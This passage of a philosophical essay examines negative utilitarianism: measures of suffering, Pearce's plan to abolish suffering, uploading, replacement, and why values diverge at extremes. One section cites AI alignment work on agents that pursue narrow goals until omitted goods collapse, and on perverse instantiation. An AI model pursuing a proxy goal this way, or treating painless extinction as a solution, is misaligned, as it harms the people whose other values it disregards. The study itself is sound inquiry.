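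Sandøe and colleagues also ask what would follow if such a change did help. If breeders removed a desire that hens would have enjoyed satisfying, someone who counts pleasure would have to count that as a loss. Someone who counts satisfied preferences would not have to, because no existing preference goes unmet. Someone who counts only suffering would find no loss on either definition.

### Measuring what is left

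If nobody suffers, the total, the worst case and the number of sufferers are all zero. The choice among these measures matters only while some suffering remains. Here are four possible outcomes, with suffering in arbitrary units.

| Population and suffering | Total | Average | Worst case | Number of sufferers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, of whom 10 suffer 200 each | 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
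| 1,000 people, who all suffer 1.5 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 suffer 5 each | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 people, who all suffer 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

The first has the fewest sufferers, the second the lowest total suffering, the third the lowest average and the fourth the mildest worst case. Adding contented people lowers the average without helping anybody, so it is a strange thing for an opponent of suffering to minimise. The average is also undefined for an empty world, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Sandøe and colleagues note that much animal-welfare law requires a minimum level of welfare for every animal. That requirement is closest to a worst-case measure.

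Metzinger wants to minimise how often negative self-model moments occur, but this measure doesn't account for how bad each one is. Someone who followed it strictly would prefer an hour of torture to two hours of boredom. Gloor avoids this by treating stronger cravings as worse, but then he needs a way to compare their strengths.

It is also unclear where zero lies. Metzinger suspects that truly neutral moments are rare, and that people call a moment neutral when they have stopped noticing the mild worry or boredom in it. In a pilot study at Mainz, advanced philosophy students received ten phone signals a day for a week and decided each time whether they would take the moment just before the signal into an eternal afterlife. They accepted about 31% of the moments. When he asked only whether they would relive the moment in this life, they accepted 28%. Metzinger does not treat the students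 as representative. The share they rejected, roughly 70%, is also not an estimate of suffering, because a person may have no wish to relive ten minutes at a bus stop even if they did not suffer there.

The zero point is most troublesome for someone who cares only about extreme suffering, because she has to decide where extreme suffering begins. If it begins at 100 units, a million people at 99 units have no extreme suffering.

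Suffering may also stop only temporarily, as it does for a patient under anaesthetic. The Scottish woman's daughter does not carry the deletion and feels pain normally, so even a painless generation could have children who suffer. Suppose a painless population has a one in a thousand chance of losing the trait in any century. It will almost certainly keep the trait for the next hundred years, but the chance of keeping it for a hundred thousand years is only about 37%. An empty planet can't guarantee a permanent end to suffering either, if sentient life might evolve again. Long-term effects matter for modest reforms too. Sandøe and colleagues point out that a small gain in welfare now can be the wrong choice if it hinders a better system later.

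### Four outcomes

The table shows whether each of four outcomes counts as success for the beings concerned. In the first, people have no sensation of pain but can still grieve and be afraid. In the second, people sense pain and fail at much of what they attempt, but nothing they experience bothers them. In the third, farm animals have no experiences at all. In the fourth, the planet is empty because everyone has been painlessly killed.

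| What must reach zero | Painless humans | Content but frustrated people | Unfeeling livestock | Empty planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed pain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Felt unpleasantness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frustrated preferences | No | No | Yes, if preferences require consciousness | Yes, unless the wishes of the dead count |
| Craving for change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative self-model moments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
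| Extreme suffering | No, if grief or terror can be extreme | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An empty planet is free of suffering under every definition in the table, with one possible exception, so redefining suffering does little to answer the elimination argument. But which living populations could also be free of suffering depends on the definition. If suffering is craving or felt unpleasantness, contented people would qualify. If it is frustrated preferences, people would have to get everything they want, which Metzinger thinks is impossible for beings whose bodies and circumstances keep changing.

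### Settling the choice

To turn "end suffering" into a definite instruction, the nurse would have to ask for something like a probability of at least 99% that, from now on, no being that can feel ever has an experience it needs to change. If that is out of reach, she would have to ask for the total of such experiences to be as low as possible, with stronger cravings counting for more. She would also have to say whether this goal takes priority over everything else, which Metzinger leaves open for his superintelligence.

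Her reactions to particular cases could help her choose. If she thinks the patient on morphine has been relieved, she isn't trying to end sensed pain. If she would feel sorry for the sleeping novelist even if the novelist never learned of the fire, she cares about frustrated preferences. And if she would choose the contented people over the empty planet when both score zero, the amount of suffering can't be her reason.

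## Does altering, uploading or replacing beings count as ending their suffering?

One of the nurse's patients, Ruth, has a damaged nerve that causes her 10 units of suffering a year, and she will probably live another forty years. The nurse can choose among five interventions. A surgeon could repair the nerve, leaving Ruth with only life's ordinary troubles, say 1 unit a year. A second procedure would change her brain so that nothing ever felt bad to her again, and a third would implant an electrode that kept her in constant bliss. A technician could make a digital copy of Ruth's mind without the pain and delete the original. Or the nurse could kill Ruth painlessly and create a happier person in her place.

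| Intervention | Suffering over forty years | Who is there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | Ruth |
| Cure | 40 | Ruth |
| Changed capacity to suffer | 0 | Ruth, altered |
| Constant bliss | 0 | Ruth, with an electrode |
| Painless copy, original deleted | 0 | The copy |
| Happier successor | 0 | Somebody else |

Judged by total suffering, the cure is the worst of the five interventions, although it is the only one that hardly anybody would object to. The nurse could also test whether an intervention is good for Ruth, and whether Ruth agreed to it beforehand, knowing what it would do and free to refuse. These tests can also conflict with each other. An unconscious patient can benefit from an operation she never agreed to, and people sometimes agree to things that are bad for them.

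### Abolishing suffering through biology

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposes to end suffering without killing anyone. Pearce, who also devised the pinprick case, wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to remove unpleasant experience from every sentient creature, and he predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be "a precisely dateable event". He is still a negative utilitarian. Ludwig Raal, who leans towards classical utilitarianism, contrasts their views in an interview with Pearce.

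Pearce thinks that social reform alone can't end suffering, because feedback mechanisms in the brain keep pulling people's mood back towards a partly inherited level, as eventually happens to lottery winners and newlyweds. He would therefore raise the level itself. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), adapted from talks he gave, compares three ways of doing so. Electrodes in the brain's reward centres give a pleasure that doesn't fade, but people who had them would stop responding to their surroundings and would not want to raise children. Drugs might work better, but everyone would need them from birth. He prefers to change people's genes. A small minority, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, are extremely happy almost all the time and still energetic and productive, and he would like everyone to be born that way.

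Pain is useful because it warns of injury. Pearce proposes that differences between good feelings would give the same warning. Suppose human feelings now range from −10 to 10, and a burnt hand feels like −8, an ordinary moment like 0 and a good meal like 3. If an engineer added 20 to each, they would feel like 12, 20 and 23. The burn would still be the worst of the three by the same margin, so people would still have a reason to pull their hand away, though the burn would no longer hurt. Someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven would still do so. Pearce suggests connecting the nerves that signal injury to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours, so that infants would learn to protect themselves by seeking pleasure.

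If this worked, Ruth would not suffer and would keep her friends, her plans and most of her tastes. On most theories of well-being, that would be good for her.

Classical and negative utilitarians have different reasons to stop there. A classical utilitarian counts the fall from 20 to 12 as a loss of 8 units, so she would prefer no dips. Pearce concedes that classical utilitarianism, combined with biotechnology, would require filling the cosmos with the greatest possible bliss and sustaining it, and he calls gradients a practical stopgap. A negative utilitarian can be satisfied with gradients because they already score zero, as the empty planet does.

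### Motivation, grief and authenticity

In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) discusses Pearce's project as part of a wider cultural wish to maximise pleasure and reduce pain, and complains that people rarely consider what success would mean.

One worry is that permanently happy people would neglect themselves, like Olds and Milner's lever-pressing rats. Pearce answers that this depends on the kind of pleasure. Raising dopamine tends to make people pursue more things, and depressed people are the ones who give up. Hyperthymic people are fair evidence that a high mood is compatible with an active life. They are weaker evidence that anyone can manage with no bad feelings, since a hyperthymic person who burns her hand presumably still hates it. The Scottish woman in the last section was slow to notice burns, which shows how much would depend on the replacement for pain. Her case doesn't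 test Pearce's scheme, because her body had no replacement. But people often accept small losses of pleasure to finish what they are doing, so they might not react quickly enough to a burn that only made them feel less good than usual.

Another objection is that your love for a friend would seem shallow if you remained ecstatic after she had a terrible accident. Pearce replies that the friend couldn't suffer either, however badly she was injured. She would only be less happy than before, and you would have far more willpower to help her recover than people have now. This is a reasonable answer for an injury but not for a death, because there is nobody left to help. A widow whose mood fell from 20 to 12 would be responding to her loss, but she would still feel better than anyone alive today ever has.

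Pearce asks why happiness should need any more justification than an experience of redness. Unlike an experience of redness, happiness can express an attitude to what has happened, and delight at a husband's funeral seems to get something wrong about his death. Perhaps people could fully appreciate a loss without being hurt by it. But anyone who would still keep the hurt because it is fitting values something besides the absence of suffering.

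Pearce argues that all states of mind depend on brain chemistry, so it makes little sense to call some kinds of happiness false. This answers the objection that chemicals contaminate happiness, but not the objection that feelings should respond to what is actually happening. The electrode would remove that response, while gradients of well-being would preserve much of it, because a person's mood would still rise with good news and fall with bad.

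### Constant bliss

With the electrode, Ruth would not suffer and would feel much more pleasure than the surgeon could give her. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble defends the "experience requirement", the view that something can benefit or harm someone only if it affects how their experiences feel. If he is right, losing touch with her sister doesn't harm Ruth as long as she never feels the loss.

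*Lopsided Lives* (2017) describes two lives with equal amounts of pleasure, one of which contains much more knowledge and friendship. Hedonism implies that the two are equally good for the people who live them, but intuitively the life with more knowledge and friendship is better. This counts against hedonism but doesn't settle Ruth's case, because the electrode would give her far more pleasure than the cure. The cure is better for her only if her friendships and projects are worth more than the extra pleasure.

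Many people's reluctance may come from status quo bias, an attachment to their current situation. *Lopsided Lives* raises this worry about Nozick's experience machine and prefers a version by the philosopher Roger Crisp, which compares two people with identical experiences, only one of whom is in a machine. This way, readers don't imagine giving up their own lives.

Pearce considers the electrode a legitimate choice for anyone who wants it, but thinks few people would want it. If no surgeon could repair Ruth's nerve and no drug helped, she might reasonably choose it, much as some dying patients choose sedation. That choice is harder to justify when a cure is available, unless pleasure is all that matters to her.

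### Approval after the change

Pearce is confident that nobody who had tried a life of bliss would go back. He argues that opponents can hold their position only if they never try the alternative, and that a person who chose bliss once would gain "a lifetime's freedom from second thoughts".

Approval of this kind is poor evidence. Suppose the nurse initially thinks a procedure has a 50% chance of being good for Ruth. If it is a nerve repair, and 90% of patients are glad they had it when it succeeds but only 10% are when it fails, Ruth's gladness should raise the nurse's estimate to 90%. But if it is an alteration that leaves 99% of people glad whether or not it was good for them, Ruth's gladness should leave the estimate at 50%. Likewise, if a procedure made everyone regret it, Ruth's regret should not change the estimate.

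Ordinary education also changes what people approve of, but a reader's love of books still counts as evidence because she could have found reading a waste of time, as some people do. Someone in constant bliss couldn't reach a negative verdict on their new life. Someone living with Pearce's gradients of bliss might, since he wants people to keep their critical insight. But he also says that giving up the new life would be "unendurably traumatic", and people who would find it so painful to leave are not well placed to judge it.

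Pearce can reasonably reply that people's present attachment to sadness has causes too. He points out that many slaves never challenged slavery and many self-confessed sinners believed they deserved hell. This is a reason to distrust refusals made before the change as well as approval given after it, but it doesn't make the approval any better as evidence.

Ruth's agreement is more useful if she gives it in advance, after hearing the arguments. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, proposes a similar standard for an imaginary AI that reaches conclusions most people reject. He thinks people might accept those conclusions if the AI could persuade them "without trickery, only through intellectual arguments". Gloor supports using technology to abolish suffering in us or our descendants, partly because people with many different values could support it. He would not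 insist on eliminating all suffering. If some people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with aching muscles and an occasional fear of falling, he thinks opponents of suffering should let them have it.

Pearce opposes forcing anyone to change, but his reason is utilitarian: even a hint of compulsion would distress people and sabotage the project. That reason doesn't apply if the nurse can alter Ruth secretly while she sleeps, knowing that she will wake up delighted. If altering her without asking would still be wrong, consent must matter for some other reason. An opponent of suffering who requires consent must also accept that some suffering will continue. Pearce grants that it will persist as long as some people have children naturally, and he expects strict control of all reproduction within a few centuries.

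### Copies and survival

Even an alteration that Ruth wanted might seem to replace her with someone else. Pearce considers the objection that a creature in perpetual bliss "would no longer be me". He replies that people who buy lottery tickets know that £20 million would change them greatly, yet they don't worry that somebody else will enjoy the money. He also doubts that any self lasts even overnight. In his view, your concern for the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow is a kind of altruism. This defence is risky because, if nobody survives even overnight, it becomes hard to explain why altering Ruth is better than killing her and creating a stranger.

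Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to distinguish them. Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a person's body on Earth, then builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers her life and carries out her plans. He argued that this psychological connection is what matters in survival, and that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

In his main argument, a surgeon transplants each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be her, since they are two different people. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would agree that she had survived, and it would be strange if both halves surviving were as bad for her as death. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. The stranger in Ruth's fifth intervention doesn't share her memories and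 character, but the digital copy does, so on Parfit's view the copying could be nearly as good for her as a cure.

Others think a person is a living animal, as Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997). If so, deleting the original kills Ruth, and the copy is someone else who falsely remembers having been burned.

The copying looks much worse if the technician forgets to delete the original. Ruth wakes up in the clinic with her nerve hurting as much as ever, and the copy's contentment does nothing for her. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but fatally damages his heart. He held that the traveller's prospect is still about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will carry on his life, though he knew that this is hard to believe. Killing Ruth an hour later, against her will, would be murder, yet the planned deletion differs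 only by that hour and by her earlier agreement. The lost hour of memories can't explain the moral difference, since some sedatives make patients lose that much. Her agreement might explain it, but only if she can't withdraw it when she wakes.

Total suffering is 400 if the original lives and 0 if the technician deletes her, whether or not there is a copy. A negative utilitarian who looks only at the total therefore has no reason to make the copy. HedWeb similarly argues that uploading does nothing for existing organic creatures unless it destroys them, which Pearce calls "a holocaust option" and refuses to consider. He is also sceptical that conventional computers could be conscious in any interesting way. A copy that felt nothing would score zero, just as a happy copy would, so the nurse could not tell from the score whether Ruth had survived or a machine was repeating her stories.

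### Counting copies

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's "super-beneficiaries" could be digital minds. Conklin (2023) explains in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* that such minds might have a greater capacity for pleasure than humans and might experience more in each hour. People could also copy them as often as the available computers allowed.

The same features could multiply suffering. Metzinger warns of "cascades of virtual copies" that experience their own existence as something bad. Suppose the technician fails to remove the pain, so Ruth's copy suffers 10 units in each year of its own experience, as the original Ruth would if left untreated. If the copy runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, it will suffer 10,000 units in one calendar year, and fifty such copies will suffer 500,000.

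A paused copy has no experiences, so it adds nothing to the total. The nurse could pause a suffering copy instead of deleting it and get the same score. The choice may still matter to the copy, because someone could restart it once there was a way to remove the pain. If nobody ever restarts it, pausing is no better for the copy than deletion.

It is harder to say whether two copies of a mind in exactly the same state, on separate computers, have one experience or two. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argued that they have two, so running a suffering mind twice produces twice as much suffering. He gave a strong reason for counting both. If identical experiences counted only once, then in a large enough universe every possible pain might already exist somewhere, and torturing a person would add no more pain.

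Deleting one of two happy copies isn't necessarily as bad as killing a person. While the two are identical, the survivor keeps all of the other's memories and plans, and on Parfit's view little is lost. After a year apart, each will have friends and memories that the other lacks. Deleting one would then destroy its memories of that year and end its new friendships, and that copy might well object, even if it remembers Ruth agreeing to the arrangement before she was copied.

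### Succession without killing

If the nurse kills Ruth and creates a happier person, the killing alone ends Ruth's pain. Death might be good for Ruth if the rest of her life would have been unbearable, but it would be equally good for her if nobody replaced her. If she has plans, then on Vinding's account her death is bad partly because it frustrates them, and a stranger's happiness doesn't compensate her for that. The person-affecting objection to replacement is that the successor's happiness helps no one who was suffering.

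Generations normally replace one another without killing, and the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö would welcome a similar end for humanity. In a 2016 newspaper article, part of which Knutsson translates, he argues that it is good for old people to give way to new generations, who see the world with fresh eyes. He thinks we should also step down for wiser, more peaceful and more innovative beings if they could live far better lives than ours. He expects these to be genetically improved people at first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson doesn't know of Tännsjö defending anywhere the killing of people to bring this about, and suggests that he may have a gradual, peaceful replacement in mind.

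A succession of that kind need not shorten anyone's life, and each couple could decide what sort of children to have, or whether to have any. Unlike killing, it can therefore respect both consent and the good of existing people. But it would leave more total suffering than killing would, because Ruth would still suffer her 400 units and everyone else would live out their lives with whatever pain they had. Somebody who prefers gradual succession to a quick and painless killing therefore can't be judging by total suffering alone.

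Knutsson observes that a negative utilitarian could adapt Tännsjö's appeal and ask why we shouldn't step down without successors, to spare future victims. Tännsjö can answer that our successors' happiness is worth having, but a negative utilitarian doesn't accept that answer. Conklin's objection to such successors is that creating ever more digital minds would exhaust the rare metals they are made from, endangering both them and us. This is a reason to limit their number, but it might no longer hold if recycling improved or the minds ran on different hardware.

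The person-affecting objection also applies to peaceful succession, though with less force. Succession prevents future suffering, which is worth doing, since nearly everyone thinks it right to avoid conceiving a child who would live in agony. But succession doesn't relieve the people who suffer now. Ruth's pain continues until she dies, and her successors never had any pain to relieve.

Much of Pearce's programme also works by succession. Drugs and gene therapy for adults could help people like Ruth, but he puts most of his hope in parents choosing their children's genes. Doctors who edit an embryo may spare that child a life of depression, but if they screen ten embryos and implant the one most likely to be cheerful, a different child is born. A society could abolish suffering entirely through screening without relieving anyone who had ever suffered, including Ruth.

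## Why do values that agree in ordinary cases conflict in extreme ones?

Almost anyone who cared about Ruth would want a surgeon to repair her nerve. A negative utilitarian would want the repair because it prevents 360 units of suffering, a classical utilitarian because Ruth would also enjoy her life more, and her sister because she loves Ruth. They disagree only when the nurse can reduce Ruth's suffering further by altering or replacing her.

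Most writers who have tried to explain this pattern were thinking about artificial intelligence, which might one day be able to pursue a goal to its limit. Their explanations apply to any agent with that much power, including R. N. Smart's ruler.

### Correlated measures

People who are best at one thing are usually good at related things, but rarely the best. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good players, but not the greatest of their time. Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, explained why in *Why the tails come apart* (2014).

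Suppose arm strength and grip strength have a correlation of 0.9, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average), the best prediction of someone's grip strength is 0.9 times their arm strength. In a population of a million, the strongest arm will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, so the best prediction for that person's grip is about 4.4. The strongest grip in the population will also be about 4.9 above average, so it probably belongs to someone else.

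Lewis illustrates the reason with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence will probably be average in conscientiousness, for a combined score of 4. For each person that intelligent, there are more than forty who are at least 3 above average, and a few of those will also be 2 above average in conscientiousness. They score at least 5 and end up richer. Extra intelligence never reduces wealth in this model. The most intelligent people are not the richest because conscientiousness matters too, and there are too few of them for many to be highly conscientious as well.

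*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) extends this to happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. Alexander suggests that a child learns the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples fit several definitions equally well, so two children can learn different definitions and not notice until they face a question on which the definitions disagree, such as whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

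He thinks we learn morality in the same way. Nearly every moral theory implies that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism would require us to fill the universe with "rats on heroin", while a religious morality would require us to spend all our time in enormous jewelled cubes singing songs of praise.

Theories of well-being agree on familiar cases largely because people take a theory seriously only if it fits their intuitions about those cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform. A note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays about improving the long-term future, compares these theories to curves drawn through the same few points. Many different curves fit the points, but they can be very far apart everywhere else.

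### From second best to abominable

Alexander doubted his own comparison of moral theories to correlated traits such as arm strength and grip strength. The man with the strongest arm still has an excellent grip, and Lewis points out that if you know only two men's heights, you should expect the one who is 6'11" to be better at basketball than the one who is 6'4". Alexander thinks a religious believer would find a universe full of bliss "completely abominable", whereas it would be nearly ideal by the believer's standards if moral theories were related in the same way as these traits. He instead compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco Bay, which share a track for several stations and then split towards opposite ends of the map.

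Two theories can agree almost perfectly in ordinary cases and still conflict like this in extreme ones. The table below uses made-up figures to show how each kind of utilitarian would score four acts. A positive score means the act is an improvement.

| Act | Change in happiness | Change in suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing a burn | +2 | −8 | +10 | +8 |
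| Vaccinating a village | +30 | −40 | +70 | +40 |
| Setting fire to a house | −20 | +50 | −70 | −50 |
| Painlessly emptying the world | −1,000 | −400 | −600 | +400 |

Across the first three acts, the correlation between the two scores is above 0.99, but it doesn't predict how they will compare on the fourth. Medicine and arson change happiness and suffering in opposite directions, so it hardly matters which of them a person counts. Emptying the world lowers both, which breaks the correlation because it depended on the kinds of act being compared.

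In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) suggests that two values may be correlated among the few options people have now, but that the correlation may fail when an agent with vast power searches a much larger space of options. His example is classical and negative utilitarians, who resemble each other in nearly everything, yet classical utilitarians would take the universe to "Bliss" and negative utilitarians would take it to "Nothingness". Carlsmith notes that the argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation breaks. In this example, the correlation breaks when someone can remove people as well as help them. Alexander remarks that utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard.

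He also suggests why a person might recoil from the extremes of her own theory. His moral intuitions, he says, tell him to follow all the train lines at once, which is easy while they share a track. Once they split, the lines end far apart, so he would feel awful wherever he got off.

### Omitted goods

The table shows that two values can conflict, but not why pursuing one of them would lead anyone to the act in the fourth row. The explanation depends on how a maximiser treats things that don't count towards her goal.

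Suppose a small community has 100 units of labour to divide among comfort, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Each good has diminishing returns, with the amount produced equal to the square root of the labour spent on it. All four matter equally, and the total value is their sum. The community has neglected comfort, so it appoints a manager and tells her to produce as much comfort as possible.

| Labour for comfort | Labour for each other good | Comfort | Other three goods together | Total value |
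|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 64 | 12 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 18.4 |
| 97 | 1 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The manager does some good at first, but after the second row she does harm. The harm is greatest at the end, when the last three units of labour add about 0.15 to comfort and take 3 from everything else. She gives up friendship because the labour it needs can be used for comfort, though she may have nothing against friendship itself.

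Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. Their own example is a system that recommends online content, with the same budget limiting four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility varies continuously and rises whenever any of them rises.
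2. All the attributes draw on one shared limit, so raising some of them eventually means lowering others.
3. An agent has a goal that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those.
4. The agent keeps changing the world until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable score on that goal.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the agent's goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could give up a little of it to get a little more of something in the goal, so the state wouldn't be final.

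That need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Their main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. For any level of utility, however terrible, the agent will then drive the person's utility down to that level or lower if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

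In the community, no good can fall below zero, so the manager's worst possible total is 10. But some real goods can fall far below zero. A person who loses her freedom may become a slave, and if slaves made everyone else more comfortable, a manager who counted only comfort would have a reason to keep them. Such losses help explain how one person's ideal can be abominable to another, which correlation alone does not explain.

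The theorem fits maximising happiness better than minimising suffering, because its proof relies on being able to gain a little more of the named good every time. Happiness can always increase, which is why a strict classical utilitarian would convert everything into whatever form of bliss takes the fewest resources to produce, but suffering can't go below zero. If everyone lived with Pearce's gradients of well-being, a negative utilitarian would have all she wanted and could leave friendship and knowledge alone. She would have a reason to sacrifice them only if she also wanted to be certain that suffering would never return, since any living population carries some risk of that and she could always sacrifice more to reduce it.

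### How much a goal would have to contain

The obvious remedy is to specify the goal in more detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum amount of information that a fixed goal about outcomes must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The goal must identify multiple acceptable outcomes in case most of them turn out to be unattainable, so the minimum is roughly the number of those outcomes multiplied by the information needed to pick out one.

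Suppose that outcomes worth at least 0.5 on average would be acceptable, that an arbitrary goal would produce outcomes worth only 0.001, and that any particular outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The formula then gives about 4 million bits, which is about as much text as a novel. The phrase "minimise total suffering" takes a couple of hundred bits.

This calculation shouldn't worry a single-value theorist as much as it seems to. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the value of one is no evidence about the value of another. (A second version relaxes this, but only within clusters of similar outcomes.) If values were independent in this way, no short rule could sum up what matters. But someone who believes that only suffering matters thinks a short rule does sum it up, and the theorem assumes she is wrong without showing it.

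In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a result that applies more easily to ordinary moral life. "Goldilocks' Law", as they call it, says that even a very crude goal can improve matters if the agent's power is limited enough. The nurse has spent twenty years reducing suffering with dressings and morphine, and on almost any view of what matters she has done a great deal of good. Her aim becomes dangerous only when someone gives her the power of the device.

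### Goals fulfilled in unintended ways

A goal can also leave out things people value because nobody thought to mention them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine achieving its goal in a way its makers never intended. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12*, gives the example of an AI that people have asked to make them smile. It might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry and ignore the things that usually make them happy. Smiles had been a good sign of happiness only because nobody was trying to produce them by other means.

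R. N. Smart's ruler looks like a similar case if the person who asks for "the least amount of avoidable suffering" is thinking of hungry and injured people who will still be alive to feel better. The person leaves that assumption unstated because it seems obvious. But a negative utilitarian has deliberately included every means of reducing suffering, so when someone points out that killing is one of them, she can't say they misunderstood her and has to either defend the result or change the theory.

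### One missing ingredient

Leaving out three of the four goods halved the community's total value. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future can lose all its value because one thing is missing, though he says this is true of only some things. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it spends eternity replaying one perfect experience. Another mind enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it actually does any of these things. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them.

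*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests treating the value of a future as the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. One very low factor then makes the total value very low, whereas if the factors were added, the others would still count. In the paper's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Many small shortfalls have a similar effect. A future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors has a value of about 0.11.

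Moorhouse and MacAskill use this model to support the broader claim that most plausible moral views count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and almost nothing suffers. Many readers would put this well above 0.5.

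On the total view, even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A view that puts a ceiling on how much good things can add avoids this, but it usually becomes demanding about bad things. Suppose one star system of flourishing people gets the future halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count separately and just as heavily. One star system of misery would then keep the future's value below half the ceiling, even if people were flourishing around all 10²² other stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill find one kind of view that is easier to satisfy, which subtracts bad from good first and puts a low ceiling on the result, but they think it has serious problems. For instance, when vast amounts of good and bad cancel out, adding one happy star system could turn a future no better than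 extinction into a nearly ideal one.

They admit that their conclusion is hard to believe, since it can mean preferring a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. It is also easy to read too much into the conclusion, because a future worth 0.01 on this scale may still delight everyone in it. The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't produce a negative value. It can therefore explain why someone would find another person's ideal worthless, but not why she would find it horrifying.

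Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of theories of well-being is closer to the conflict between single values. Today a hedonist and someone who also values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would help people in much the same ways, because money, health and education benefit people on both theories. They expect this agreement to end once a civilisation can design new kinds of being. It could fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but never learn or choose anything. Someone who values knowledge and friendship would think that nearly everything had been lost. A hedonist would think the same of a universe full of scholars and friends, because the same resources could have produced far more bliss.

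### If nothing was left out

The account of omitted goods works only if some good was omitted, and a committed hedonist denies that any was. In her view, only the comfort column in the community's table, or a similar column for happiness, measures value. The last row is then the best, with twice the value of an even split. If she is right, a goal that includes happiness leaves out nothing that matters, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to it. She can agree that people care about friendship and knowledge, and explain that they learned to because both so reliably made them happy.

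Carlsmith reports that several of his friends endorse futures of the kind Yudkowsky calls worthless, in which the same bliss is repeated forever or lived inside experience machines. This is some evidence that the goods missing from those futures are not obvious to everyone. He adds that if small differences in values ruin everything, the problem arises between people too. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would then each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste.

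The hedonist can even use Alexander's account to defend her view, since it supports Hare's point that feelings learned from ordinary cases may be a poor guide to extraordinary ones. But she also learned her theory from ordinary cases. She came to believe that only happiness matters because that belief fitted what she knew, and the belief that friendship also matters fits ordinary life about equally well. If familiar cases can't show that friendship has value of its own, they can't rule it out either.

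We should therefore expect people to recoil from the extremes whether or not the hedonist is right, so the recoil alone can't settle the question. If there are many goods, people recoil because most of them are missing from the extreme cases. If pleasure is the only good, they recoil because they are still attached to things that used to produce it.

Small cases in which values that usually agree conflict are more informative than extreme ones. Suppose two of the nurse's patients die equally contented. One spent her last afternoon with her son. The other was confused and mistook a stranger for her son. If the nurse thinks the first woman had the better afternoon, she cares about something besides how it felt. A hedonist could also call this judgement a habit, but could less easily argue that the case is too unfamiliar for the nurse to judge well, because nurses see deaths like these every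 year.

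## Can the value be revised so that the rejected outcome no longer follows?

If the nurse thinks the woman who spent her last afternoon with her son had the better afternoon, the nurse values something besides the absence of suffering. She could revise her theory rather than abandon it, either by changing what it counts, in the hope that emptying the world no longer comes out best, or by keeping the value and dropping the requirement to maximize it.

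### Letting happiness count

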